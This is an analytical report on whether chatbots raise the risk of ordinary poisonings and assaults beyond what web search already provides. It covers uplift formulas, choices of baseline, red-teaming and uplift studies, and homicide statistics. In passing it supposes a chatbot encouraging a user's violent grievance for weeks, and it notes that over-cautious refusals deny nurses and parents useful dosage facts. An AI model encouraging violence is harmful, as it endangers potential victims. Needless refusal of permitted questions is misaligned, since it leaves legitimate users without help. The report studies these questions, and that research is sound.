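# Do Chatbots Add to the Risk of Ordinary Poisonings and Assaults?

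## What marginal uplift means

Some people ask chatbots about poisons, medicines and weapons, and a few of them have later stood trial for hurting someone. In August 2026, a court in Seoul sentenced a 20-year-old woman to life in prison for killing two men. The judges found that she had learned of the risk of death through ChatGPT "and other platforms" (The Korea Times, 2026).

Marginal uplift is the change in the chance or severity of harm that comes from having a chatbot, compared with the same person using the next-best source. Libraries, medicine labels and the open web have long carried facts about dangerous substances, so a person who got such a fact from a chatbot could usually have got it elsewhere. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relied on this point when the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued the company. Its spokesman said ChatGPT had given "information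 that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", in a statement quoted in Martin (2026), *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Whether or not this is a good defence, it depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot.

### The acts and the terms

*Interpersonal violence and mental health* (Tol, 2020) sets out the World Health Organization's three kinds of violence: self-directed violence, which people inflict on themselves; collective violence, which states, militias and other large groups commit; and interpersonal violence, in which individuals or small groups harm other individuals or small groups. Low-tech interpersonal violence is a narrower class, in which one or a few people attack particular victims by everyday means and without specialist skill. It includes poisoning a relative or assaulting a partner,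 but not a mass shooting like the one in Florida. OpenAI's argument about public information, however, applies just as well to a poisoning.

This report excludes suicide because the person asking and the person at risk are the same, which changes what a good answer looks like and what evidence would be relevant. It excludes cybercrime because cybercrime does harm through computer systems. It separates ordinary poisonings from mass-casualty weapons by scale and skill rather than by type of substance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and counts only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. Its chemical category covers toxic chemicals that injure through a reaction in the body. A household poisoning would fit that description but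 fall far below the casualty threshold.

Ordinary violence gets little separate attention in the main surveys of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts malicious use under four headings: criminal activity involving AI-generated content (scams, fraud, blackmail, faked intimate images), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. It has no heading for poisonings and assaults between individuals.

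A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to write text from a very large body of existing text. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the user has to pick one, read it and judge whether it applies, while a chatbot gives a single answer and takes follow-up questions about the user's circumstances. If chatbots add to the danger, this convenience is an obvious possible reason.

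A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot gives no substantive answer. The number of refusals doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, because the person can rephrase the question, try another chatbot or go back to the search engine.

A chat log is the stored record of a user's conversation, which the company holds or the police recover from a device. After the Florida shooting, OpenAI found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and passed the information to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But anyone can download an "open" model and run it on their own machine, and by default its developer doesn't see the conversation.

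### The formula

Written out, marginal uplift is a subtraction:

$$U = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{chatbot}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{same person, same intent, next-best source})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Harm is a definite event, such as the death or injury of a particular person within a stated period. The first term is the chance of that event when the person has a chatbot. The second term, the baseline, is the chance of the same event without the chatbot but with everything else unchanged, including web search, books, package leaflets and whatever the person already knows. If the concern is that harm becomes more severe rather than more frequent, both terms use expected severity instead of probability.

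The definition specifies "same person, same intent" because people who ask a chatbot about poisons may be more determined, or more isolated, than people who never ask. A plain comparison of the two groups would attribute those existing differences to the chatbot. The definition therefore fixes intent at the moment before the person turns to any source. If a conversation then hardens the person's resolve or talks them out of the idea, that change is part of the uplift.

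So the result can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework, notes that a "treatment effect" may go in either direction, while "uplift" suggests improvement. It also describes how loosely organisations use the word. RAND, an American research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Two statements about "uplift" may therefore refer to unrelated quantities, so it helps to check what is being subtracted from what in each.

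Each probability also splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attempt})$$

A chatbot can raise the chance that a person attempts a poisoning or assault, or the chance that the attempt succeeds. Onboarding uplift, which is help with starting and keeping going, raises the first. Help with completing the act raises the second. A test of how well people perform an assigned task will measure the second effect but mostly miss the first, because the experimenter has already decided for them that they will begin.

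The choice of "next-best source" can change how much uplift a chatbot appears to provide. Gupta and colleagues compare against ordinary internet search, open literature and community forums. Someone assessing a single company's product might fairly compare it with rival chatbots, but then its uplift will look small even if chatbots as a class add a good deal. The question about poisonings and assaults concerns the class, so web search and existing knowledge make the better baseline. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built into them, so people in a supposedly AI-free comparison group may get AI help without looking for it. They may also use a commercial chatbot after hours. If the AI help works, both kinds of use shrink the measured difference between the groups.

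### Answering and making a difference

Public arguments often confuse the claim that a chatbot answered a dangerous question with the claim that its answer made a difference. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people with the same harmful intent ask a chatbot a dangerous question, all get a correct answer, and 22 go on to injure someone. If 20 of the 1,000 would have done so using a search engine instead, the uplift is 2 in 1,000. An investigator reading the logs would find 22 injuries that followed a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot deterred no one who would otherwise have injured someone, it made the difference in two of those cases, but the investigator could not tell from the logs which two.

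A chatbot could also raise the chance of harm without giving any dangerous facts, by treating a plan as reasonable or keeping up a person's interest in it over several weeks.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to argue for a new kind of safety testing. Most current tests, they argue, check whether a model ever emits dangerous content. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, typically ends once the harmful text appears, and reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could manage using web search. Vaccaro and colleagues want experiments with three arms: people with conventional tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-only arm helps to distinguish real collaboration from a user simply handing in the model's output.

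In weapons research, for example, Gupta and colleagues found that plans people wrote with a model's help were sometimes rated equal to expert instruction. But the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools for only one of the four weapon types, radiological weapons.

### Where the measure came from

The measure comes from debates about biological weapons. In 2023 Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave students without scientific training information relevant to dangerous pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show what the same students would have found by themselves. RAND then randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability. Gupta and colleagues, who recount this history, report a p-value of 0.64,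 meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the study could not rule out a moderate effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023.

The idea took its general form in a second argument, over open models. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall them, and some people wanted to restrict their publication. An early policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), recommended that practitioners consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed ones or to existing technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this advice into a six-step procedure. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing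 risk, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of what the model adds to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainties. By this standard, six of the seven misuse studies they examined were incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish an added risk by itself.

Marginal uplift concerns what one person with one intention is likely to do. Marginal risk in this sense is broader because it also includes how society responds.

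The idea then moved into policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that policymakers focus on whether AI models pose risks beyond those that society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. Bommasani had also co-led the 2024 paper, so the two are not independent endorsements. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already cheap and accessible.

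### When the act needs little skill

Measures of uplift designed for biological weapons rest on assumptions that don't fit poisonings or assaults well. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, produce an agent, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, and can fail at any stage through lack of skill. The obvious experiment is therefore to give novices a chatbot and see whether they get further. Gupta and colleagues required participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts of their study to have passed at least one relevant college course, because they were interested in people with a little training. Ordinary violence doesn't require such training or involve most of those stages.

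If nearly anyone can already carry out an act, a chatbot has little room to make them better at it. But most people who could commit such an act never try, so the first factor in the equation, the chance of an attempt, is low and could rise a lot. Skill was the bottleneck in the biological case, but here the bottleneck is more likely to be willingness and opportunity, and we can learn little about either from an experiment on technical performance.

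Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. This ratio suits tasks that almost nobody can complete unaided. It becomes infinite when the unaided score is zero, which they treat as a sign that the system has made something new possible. They give a ratio of five as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. But if one person in five can complete a simple task with a search engine, the ratio cannot exceed five even if everyone succeeds with the chatbot, so almost any chatbot would fall below a threshold set at that level.

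For common acts, the difference is more useful than the ratio because multiplying it by the number of people who have the intent and use a chatbot gives the expected number of additional harms. In the invented example above, the ratio is only 1.1, but the difference is 2 in 1,000. A rise from one in a million to five in a million has a ratio of five, but the difference is 500 times smaller. Specialists in mass-casualty weapons care about such rare events because one attack would hurt far more people than one poisoning. For low-tech violence, a small uplift could matter and also be very hard to detect.

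### What each kind of evidence can show

A person either had the chatbot or did not, so researchers can observe only one term of the formula for that person. Every method has to estimate the other.

Randomised trials measure marginal uplift most directly. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly choose which participants get a chatbot and which get only ordinary sources, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. But these trials have limited realism, because no ethical experiment lets participants hurt anyone. Researchers instead score written plans or harmless stand-in tasks, and must then argue that the scores are relevant to real violence. Volunteers also lack the intent that the formula holds fixed.

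Homicide and mortality records cover real deaths across whole populations, so they could reveal a large rise after chatbots spread, or make one implausible. But it is hard to attribute a change to chatbots when so much else changed in the same years, and a small effect would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

Tests that compare chatbot answers with web search results measure only whether the chatbot's information is more specific or more usable. If it isn't, the chatbot seems unlikely to provide much uplift through information, though it could still do so by encouraging someone to cause harm. Even much better information adds to harm only if someone acts on it.

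Criminal cases involve real people with real intent, which the experiments lack, and often include a dated record of questions and answers. That record can be strong evidence of what a defendant knew, which is how the Seoul court used it. It is poor evidence of uplift because it does not show what the defendant would have done with a search engine. Court cases also leave out people who asked and did nothing, since a case reaches court because harm occurred or nearly did. Company monitoring covers many more conversations, including those that led to no harm, and can indicate how often people raise violent subjects, but it seldom shows what they did next.

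We can use theory to work out which of these findings would count for or against an effect, and whether the availability of the same facts elsewhere is enough to rule one out. Studies of refused medical questions are instead about what users lose when chatbots are cautious. A question about the safe limit of a medicine is dual-use because a nurse, a parent and a poisoner might all ask it in the same words. When a chatbot declines to answer, the nurse and the parent lose useful information, whether or not the poisoner could have found the figure on the label.

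## Does free availability settle the question?

OpenAI has pointed out that the facts are already public. Those who think this settles the question add that most poisonings and assaults take little knowledge anyway. In their view, people are held back by having no wish to hurt anyone, or by lacking access to the victim or the means, and a chatbot provides neither motive nor access.

The argument needs those further steps because a chatbot could still help a great deal as a tutor if the facts were public but the act took years of training. This is the worry about biological weapons. Even there, Kapoor and colleagues note, access to information might not be a major barrier, and stronger defences may lie at later stages of an attack. If information isn't the main obstacle to causing a pandemic, it is hard to see how it could be for an ordinary assault. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management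 Framework* states the general rule that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible.

Free availability nearly settles the question for assaults, at least as far as information goes, because nobody needs instructions to hit someone. The argument is weaker for poisonings, because a person can be badly wrong about what a substance does, and victims sometimes survive as a result.

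### What a chatbot can do with public facts

A fact can be public without reaching the person who would misuse it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a similar claim, that an AI company does no harm by weakening its safeguards when a rival's equally capable model already lacks them. They argue that, for deliberate misuse, this is true only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt that bad actors always know or can always switch, and they think it unlikely that a second model adds nothing.

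The same conditions apply if the alternative is a search engine. Someone may not know what to search for, or may give up after finding pages that disagree or a general statement that may not fit their case. A chatbot can gather the facts, relate them to the person's circumstances and answer follow-up questions. It can also explain something the person found elsewhere, so the two sources together may help more than either alone.

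People have long used photo-editing software to make fake sexual images of others. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open image models added considerable risk, because non-experts could use them far more easily and could target specific people. They rated the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools. So the fact that people could already do something doesn't always mean that a new tool adds little risk. The comparison with violence is imperfect, because an image model produces the harmful image itself, while a chatbot user must still carry out the entire poisoning or assault.

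The free-availability argument also accounts only for the facts a chatbot supplies. Unlike a book, a chatbot responds to its user. It may go along with a grievance for weeks, or it may question the person's plan, suggest talking to someone and give them time to cool off. Public information doesn't substitute for either kind of conversation, and we can't tell from theory alone which is more common or has more effect.

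### Four stages, multiplied

An act of violence can fail to happen at several points. The person may never decide to start, may not know enough, may lack the means (including access to the victim), or may not carry it through. With D, K, M and C for passing these stages, the chance of harm is:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(D) \times P(K \mid D) \times P(M \mid D, K) \times P(C \mid D, K, M)$$

Each factor is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier stages passes the next one, and C covers both persisting and succeeding. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models AI-assisted cyberattacks in much the same way, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that the whole sequence of steps succeeds, and the damage from each success.

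This example uses invented figures. Of 10,000 people who have thought seriously about hurting someone, one in ten decides to start. Of those, 95% know enough, half of those have the means, and a fifth of those carry it through, resulting in 95 harmful acts. Only the first two stages change in the table.

| Invented case | Decides to start | Knows enough | Harmful acts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
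| No chatbot | 0.10 | 0.95 | 95 | – |
| Better informed | 0.10 | 0.99 | 99 | +4% |
| More people start | 0.12 | 0.95 | 114 | +20% |
| Better informed, fewer start | 0.09 | 0.99 | 89 | −6% |

Removing four-fifths of the remaining ignorance adds four acts, while a seemingly modest change in decisions, affecting two people in a hundred, adds 19.

The difference comes from how much each probability can still rise. No probability can exceed 1, so improving a stage that people already pass 95% of the time can raise the total by at most 5.3%, however good the information becomes. If 10% of people now decide to start, that share could in principle rise tenfold. An increase to just over 10.5% would do as much harm as a chatbot that left nobody ignorant.

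Murray and colleagues use a similar shortcut. In their cyberattack models, they don't estimate AI's effect on any step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time. AI could increase such a step's success rate by at most about 18% (from 85% to 100%), and experts can need up to a month of part-time work to produce the estimates for a single risk model. An analyst who followed this rule in the invented case would skip the knowledge stage and spend the effort on motivation.

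Headroom shows only where a large effect is possible. The arithmetic does not show that chatbots raise the share of people who start, whether through encouragement or practical help (onboarding uplift). The last row of the table shows that a chatbot could make everyone better informed and still reduce violence if it talked enough people out of starting.

The percentages also need to be converted into absolute numbers, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends for added risk. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks, for example, would kill far more people than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks. The 20% in the table amounts to 19 acts among 10,000 people who had already thought seriously about violence. Among 10,000 members of the general public, it would amount to far fewer.

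### When one stage moves another

Each row of the table changes one or two of the numbers and keeps the rest fixed, which assumes that no stage affects another. This is a stronger assumption than the multiplication needs, since multiplying is valid as long as each factor is conditional on the earlier stages. The stronger assumption could mislead in at least three ways.

The 95% has to describe the people who decide to start, and they may know less than the general public. Suppose only 70% of them know enough, and a chatbot raises this to 90%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the number of acts rises 29%, from 70 to 90. Information would then matter more than the shift in decisions did. The free-availability argument therefore depends on what the people who decide to start already know, and showing that a fact is on the web doesn't establish that they know it.

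Knowledge can also affect the decision, because someone who becomes confident that a plan would work may be more willing to begin. If better information takes the knowledge stage from 0.95 to 0.99 and the added confidence takes the decision stage from 0.10 to 0.11, the total rises from 95 to 109, mostly because of the change in the decision stage. A factual answer could have this effect even if it contained no encouragement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although they would expect more people to try as success became more likely.

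The third problem, by contrast, lowers the estimate. People who start only because of a chatbot may be less committed than those who would have started anyway. If the 200 such people in the invented case follow through half as often as the others, they add about 10 acts instead of 19.

The estimate also depends on whether failures within the knowledge stage are independent. Suppose ordinary sources inform 95% of people and a chatbot alone would inform 80%. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, a chatbot would fail to inform 20% of the remaining 5%, leaving 1% uninformed, which gives the 0.99 in the table. Murray and colleagues use this formula for alternative routes to the same goal. But the failures are probably related. The figure approaches 1 if a chatbot helps the people who can't make sense of search results, and stays near 0.95 if those people can't frame a useful question for either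 source.

So the simple table is a reasonable guide for assaults, because nearly everyone knows enough to commit one. It is less reliable for poisonings, because the share of would-be attackers who know enough is uncertain and confidence may matter more to the decision to attack.

### Opportunity, planning and substitution

Criminologists have argued for decades about how much crime depends on motive and how much on circumstances. In routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, with no one there able to prevent it. Under this theory, crime can rise without any change in motives if daily life brings offenders and targets together more often.

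On this theory, chatbots have a limited role because a conversation doesn't put anyone in the same room as a victim. That supports the free-availability argument where access to victims is scarce. Within a household, the attacker already has that access, so a chatbot can add little at the means stage, and whether an attack happens depends even more on the decision to attack.

A chatbot can influence only those attackers who consult it beforehand. Many assaults begin in a quarrel and are over within minutes. A poisoning usually involves some preparation, which leaves time for a conversation that could help, encourage or dissuade the poisoner. Averaging poisonings and assaults together could hide an effect that occurs only in planned cases.

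"They would have found it elsewhere" is a claim about substitution, which criminologists call displacement. Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke argued in 1987 that displacement isn't automatic, because offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, and someone blocked from one offence may turn to another or give up. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of schemes that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and the reverse in 27%, where crime also fell in places or forms that the scheme hadn't targeted.

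Those schemes mostly changed physical settings, and a search engine is a much closer substitute for a chatbot than one street is for another. The review therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would give up after a chatbot refused to help them, but it is evidence against assuming that all of them would carry on.

Switching from one means of attack to another also affects how severe the harm is. In 1968, Franklin Zimring compared gun and knife attacks in Chicago and found that the gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill. He argued that many killers had no settled intention to kill, so the weapon at hand helped determine whether the victim died. If a chatbot led someone to switch from one kind of attack to another, the uplift would be the difference in expected harm, which could be positive, negative or zero. An analyst who counted only poisonings would record an increase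 even if the person would otherwise have injured the same victim in another way.

### What belongs in the baseline

All these comparisons need a figure for what would happen without the chatbot. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues use search engines and other earlier technologies as the baseline, but they don't conclude that free availability settles the question. They describe the evidence on AI's risks as inconclusive and therefore argue for policies that would produce more evidence, such as systems for reporting harms that occur after release.

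Quantitative modellers have to put numbers on the baseline. Murray and colleagues first use historical rates, past cases and incident reports to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how AI would change each one. As an attention check, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the expert objected to all three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study, defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. Applied to poisonings, that definition would overstate the present effect, since many would-be poisoners never consult a chatbot or don't use it well.

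Both approaches exclude AI from the baseline, but many developers include it. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Those frameworks concern catastrophic harms, but the choice of baseline raises the same difficulty for everyday violence.

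*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose, to continue the invented case, that each of eight successive chatbots raises the number of harmful acts by 3% over the one before. The total climbs from 95 to about 120, an increase of 27%, yet no single release adds more than four acts.

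*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that companies share no baseline that would reveal it. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer could shrink its apparent contribution by releasing the same improvements in smaller steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially.

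Developers can reasonably reply that a company deciding what to release today can't restore the conditions of 2023. If a rival's chatbot already gives a would-be poisoner the same help, withholding it may disadvantage legitimate users without protecting anyone. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI defended their policies along these lines, and that OpenAI also committed to keeping its safeguards stronger than such a rival's. A baseline that includes rival chatbots is the right one for the company's decision, provided that people really would switch to them.

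But the reply applies to only one company at a time. If two chatbots would each give the same help, removing only one makes no difference, so each company can truthfully report zero uplift, even though removing both might make a difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all the operators liable. Rivals can also change their conduct. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, though it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

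An assessor can report the added risk against two baselines, one that includes rival chatbots and one with no chatbots. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least make clear which kind of baseline they use.

In the stage model, if 95% of would-be attackers already know enough, a series of chatbots can add at most 5.3% through knowledge. The eight increases of 3% in the example therefore couldn't all come from better information. Most of the combined 27% rise would have to come through other stages, and the largest increase could come from the decision to start.

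## What homicide and mortality records show

Any extra killings due to chatbots should appear in official death records, whichever stage of an attack the chatbots affect. But homicidal poisonings are so rare that a moderate increase would be hard to see, and officials don't agree on how to count them.

### How rare homicidal poisoning is

In 1980–89, US police forces reported to the FBI 292 homicides in which one offender poisoned one victim. These made up 0.14% of all homicides in the decade. Unknown offenders were 20 to 30 times as common in these poisonings as in other homicides.

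Death certificates, which doctors, coroners and medical examiners complete, record a higher figure of 523 homicidal poisonings for 1999–2005, about 75 a year, or 0.26 per million people a year. The rate was highest among babies under one, at 2.05 per million, and was also raised among people aged 85 and over, at 0.56. Many of the victims do not fit the usual picture of poisoning as a crime between spouses. Medicines were the most common poison.

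Local records fall in the same range. *Murder By Poison* (Swalwell, 2007) found 12 poisonings among 3,601 homicides, or 0.33%, in 20 years of files at the San Diego County medical examiner's office. Earlier reports ranged from 0.14% to 0.5%.

The most recent detailed count is for 2022 and appears in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, by Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues, who used a national system that combines death certificates with coroners' and police reports. They counted 105 poisonings among 22,395 homicides (0.47%), compared with 17,076 shootings. The poisoning rate was about 0.35 per million people, somewhat above the 1999–2005 rate, but the two rates come from systems that define homicide differently, so the difference doesn't show that poisonings increased.

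Germany has little official data on homicidal poisonings, so Ohm and Seifert (2025), in *Systematic analysis of homicidal poisonings in Germany*, searched the archives of four newspapers and magazines. They found 63 cases since the 1950s, with roughly 320 victims. Medicines accounted for 72% of these victims, compared with 39% in German poisonings generally, most of which are accidents. About 70% of the homicide cases' victims died, compared with fewer than 0.1% in poisonings generally.

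Neither contrast is strong evidence about typical household poisonings. A quarter of the offenders were medical staff, and one nurse killed 85 people, so the percentages of victims largely reflect hospital killings. The killers in those cases already had professional knowledge and access, and would have learned little from a chatbot. The death rate is also misleading, because attempts that do no serious harm rarely come to light.

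Ohm and Seifert found 13 cases from the four decades before 1989, 25 from 2010–2019 and another 15 from 2020–2023. They attribute the sharp rise after 2010 to more reporting, since online news sites have unlimited space. Police figures support this explanation, as murders and manslaughters in Germany fell from 1,468 in 1993 to 565 in 2015. Most of the rise came before modern chatbots.

### The warning about partner poisonings

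In January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned police that people were increasingly using chemical and biological toxins against their partners. Fox News reported that DHS had "moderate confidence" in this judgment, which it based on police reports, medical-centre data and documented cases from the previous five years. The department partly blamed easy access to information, according to *Poison Is Becoming An 'Increasingly' Used Method In Domestic Violence Cases* in Black Enterprise. If it is right about that, chatbots could make the problem worse.

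The crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *A Poisonous Crime Analysis*, doubts that there is a trend to explain. The bulletin isn't public, but he quotes a news account of its figures: 17 incidents between 2014 and 2025, at least 11 deaths, and more than half of the incidents in the last five years. Asher, who used to work for the CIA, can't see how anyone could have moderate confidence in a trend based on so few cases. A few well-publicised prosecutions could also make it look as if there were a trend.

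A rough calculation partly supports him. If 17 incidents fell at random across 12 years, about seven would land in the last five. Nine or more would land there about 24% of the time, so nine would be unremarkable. Twelve or more would land there less than 2% of the time, so twelve would be much better evidence that the pattern wasn't chance. "More than half" could mean either number. Black Enterprise gives another count, at least 16 accusations or convictions since 2019, which suggests that the total depends heavily on what qualifies as a case.

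Asher found 36 poisonings in FBI records for 2014–2025 in which police identified the killer as a current or former partner, about three a year. Poisoning homicides overall are more common than they were 15 years ago, but he found no measurable increase over the last five years. He concedes that the data don't identify the poison, so killings with the toxins that worried DHS could have increased even if the total held steady.

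Both the FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded their highest number of poisoning homicides in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. This is weak evidence that chatbots contributed, because the rise began about two decades earlier and the numbers stopped climbing after 2023 even as many more people took up chatbots. Poisonings by family members also peaked in 2023, at 13 deaths, which Asher calls a blip.

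### Why the CDC and FBI counts differ

By Asher's count, poisonings have made up about 0.8% of homicides in the CDC's data since 2020 and 0.1% in the FBI's. The figures differ partly because the CDC uses death certificates and the FBI uses police reports. The person who certifies a death gives its cause and classifies it as natural, accidental, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Police decide separately whether to report a murder.

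These judgments are most likely to differ on overdoses. A medical examiner may classify an overdose as a homicide because someone else supplied or administered the drug. The death then gets one of the codes for homicidal poisoning. *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* shows that these include a code for drugs. If police treat the same death as an accident or a drug offence, it never enters the FBI's murder figures. The FBI's tables also list narcotics separately from poison. If Asher counted only the "poison" category, that would explain much of the gap.

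Counting rules differ even within the CDC. Forsberg and colleagues leave out unintentional drug deaths even when prosecutors charged the supplier with homicide. About 24,000 people died by homicide in 2022. If Asher's figure of 0.8% held that year, death certificates would have shown about 190 poisonings, while Forsberg and colleagues counted 105. Their system covers only parts of California, Florida and Texas, which accounts for a small share of the difference. The treatment of overdoses probably accounts for more.

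Overdoses can distort the count of poisoning homicides because they vastly outnumber them. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit organisation, puts preventable poisoning deaths at 75,761 in 2024, of which 96% were drug overdoses. If certifiers classified one in 1,000 of these deaths as homicide, they would add 76 to the homicide count, as many as the annual total in 1999–2005. Preventable poisoning deaths had fallen by 24% since 2023. At the same one-in-1,000 rate, that fall would have lowered the homicide count by about 25 even if the number of actual murders had not changed.

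Over a longer period, the opioid epidemic may also explain part of the rise in the CDC's homicide figures, since preventable poisoning deaths in 2024 were still more than six times the 1999 level.

A change in the law could distort the count even faster. Since September 2023, Texas has required certain death certificates to use the term "Fentanyl Poisoning" or "Fentanyl Toxicity", according to *New Legislation* from the Texas Department of State Health Services. That wording concerns the cause of death, but a draft before the Texas Legislature would also have made "homicide" the default classification unless the medical examiner established otherwise. If it had passed, the national count of homicidal poisonings could have multiplied with no increase in murders.

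### How large a rise would be visible

Even perfect records would have trouble revealing a small effect. Suppose the long-run average is 75 deaths a year, as in 1999–2005. If the deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the yearly count, a measure of its chance variation, is the square root of the average:

$$\sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$$

The count would fall within nine deaths of the average in about two-thirds of years. A 10% rise would add seven or eight deaths, which is less than this ordinary variation.

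An analyst might raise an alarm in any year when the count reached 92, about two standard deviations above the average. With no real change, this would happen in about 3% of years. If the average rose by 10%, it would happen in only about one year in six. The average would have to rise by a third, to 100, for it to happen in four years out of five.

Combining several years of records makes smaller percentage rises detectable, because the expected total grows in proportion to the number of years while chance variation grows only with its square root. The last column below gives the smallest rise an analyst would detect four times out of five.

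| Years combined | Expected deaths | Chance variation | Smallest rise reliably seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 9 (12%) | 34% |
| 3 | 225 | 15 (7%) | 19% |
| 5 | 375 | 19 (5%) | 15% |
| 10 | 750 | 27 (4%) | 10% |

These figures are optimistic because they depend on knowing the earlier average exactly. If the analyst has to estimate that average, detecting a 10% rise takes about 22 years of data from before chatbots and another 22 from after. With the 2022 count of 105 as the baseline, the smallest rise that can be reliably detected in one year falls only slightly, from 34% to 28%.

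The deaths aren't fully independent either. One nurse was responsible for more than a quarter of the victims in the German review. A single such killer could push a year's total past the alarm threshold, so real counts vary more than the formula implies.

A large effect on chatbot users could also go unnoticed in the national total. Suppose people who consult chatbots would have committed a tenth of all homicidal poisonings without them, and chatbots double that number. The total would rise by only 10%, from 75 to about 83, and an analyst would probably miss the increase.

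If recorded poisonings had doubled to 150 a year, however, the change would have been obvious within a year. Asher found no large recent increase, which is good evidence that chatbots haven't caused a huge rise in recorded deaths, but almost no evidence against five or ten extra deaths a year.

### Poisonings that nobody recognises

The records include only the poisonings that someone recognises. Fox News reported that, according to DHS, cases often look like natural illness at first. In the German cases, a treating doctor was the first to suspect poisoning in 17% of them and the victim in only 2%. Ohm and Seifert add that some deaths are never autopsied and that autopsies miss some poisonings. Swalwell wondered how many cases go undetected, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

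The number of recorded deaths is the true number multiplied by the share that investigators recognise:

$$\text{recorded} = \text{true} \times \text{share recognised}$$

If investigators recognise a constant share of homicidal poisonings, a 10% rise in true cases produces a 10% rise in recorded ones, and missed cases only leave the analyst with fewer deaths to study. A change in the share is more serious because it can hide a real rise or create a false one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 150 people a year die by homicidal poisoning and investigators recognise half, giving 75 recorded deaths. If the true number rises to 165 but recognition falls to 45%, the recorded number is about 74. If the true number stays at 150 but recognition improves to 55%, the recorded number is 82 or 83, a false rise of about 10%.

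Recognition of poisonings could rise or fall. A national warning may prompt doctors and police to consider poisoning more often, and investigators can find evidence in saved chat logs that they would once have lacked. But better-informed offenders might be harder to catch. Combining more years of data does not correct for such a shift, and recognition has more time to change over a longer period.

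Some homicides may also be recorded in other categories. Forsberg and colleagues recorded 5,292 deaths of undetermined intent in 2022, of which 60.7%, or about 3,200, were poisonings. Most of these probably weren't homicides, because the usual doubt is whether the death was an accident or a suicide. But if one in 30 was, the homicide count of 105 would roughly double.

Mortality records also omit everyone who survives. If chatbots led to more attempts but most of the additional victims recovered, the number of deaths would barely change.

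### Assaults and planning

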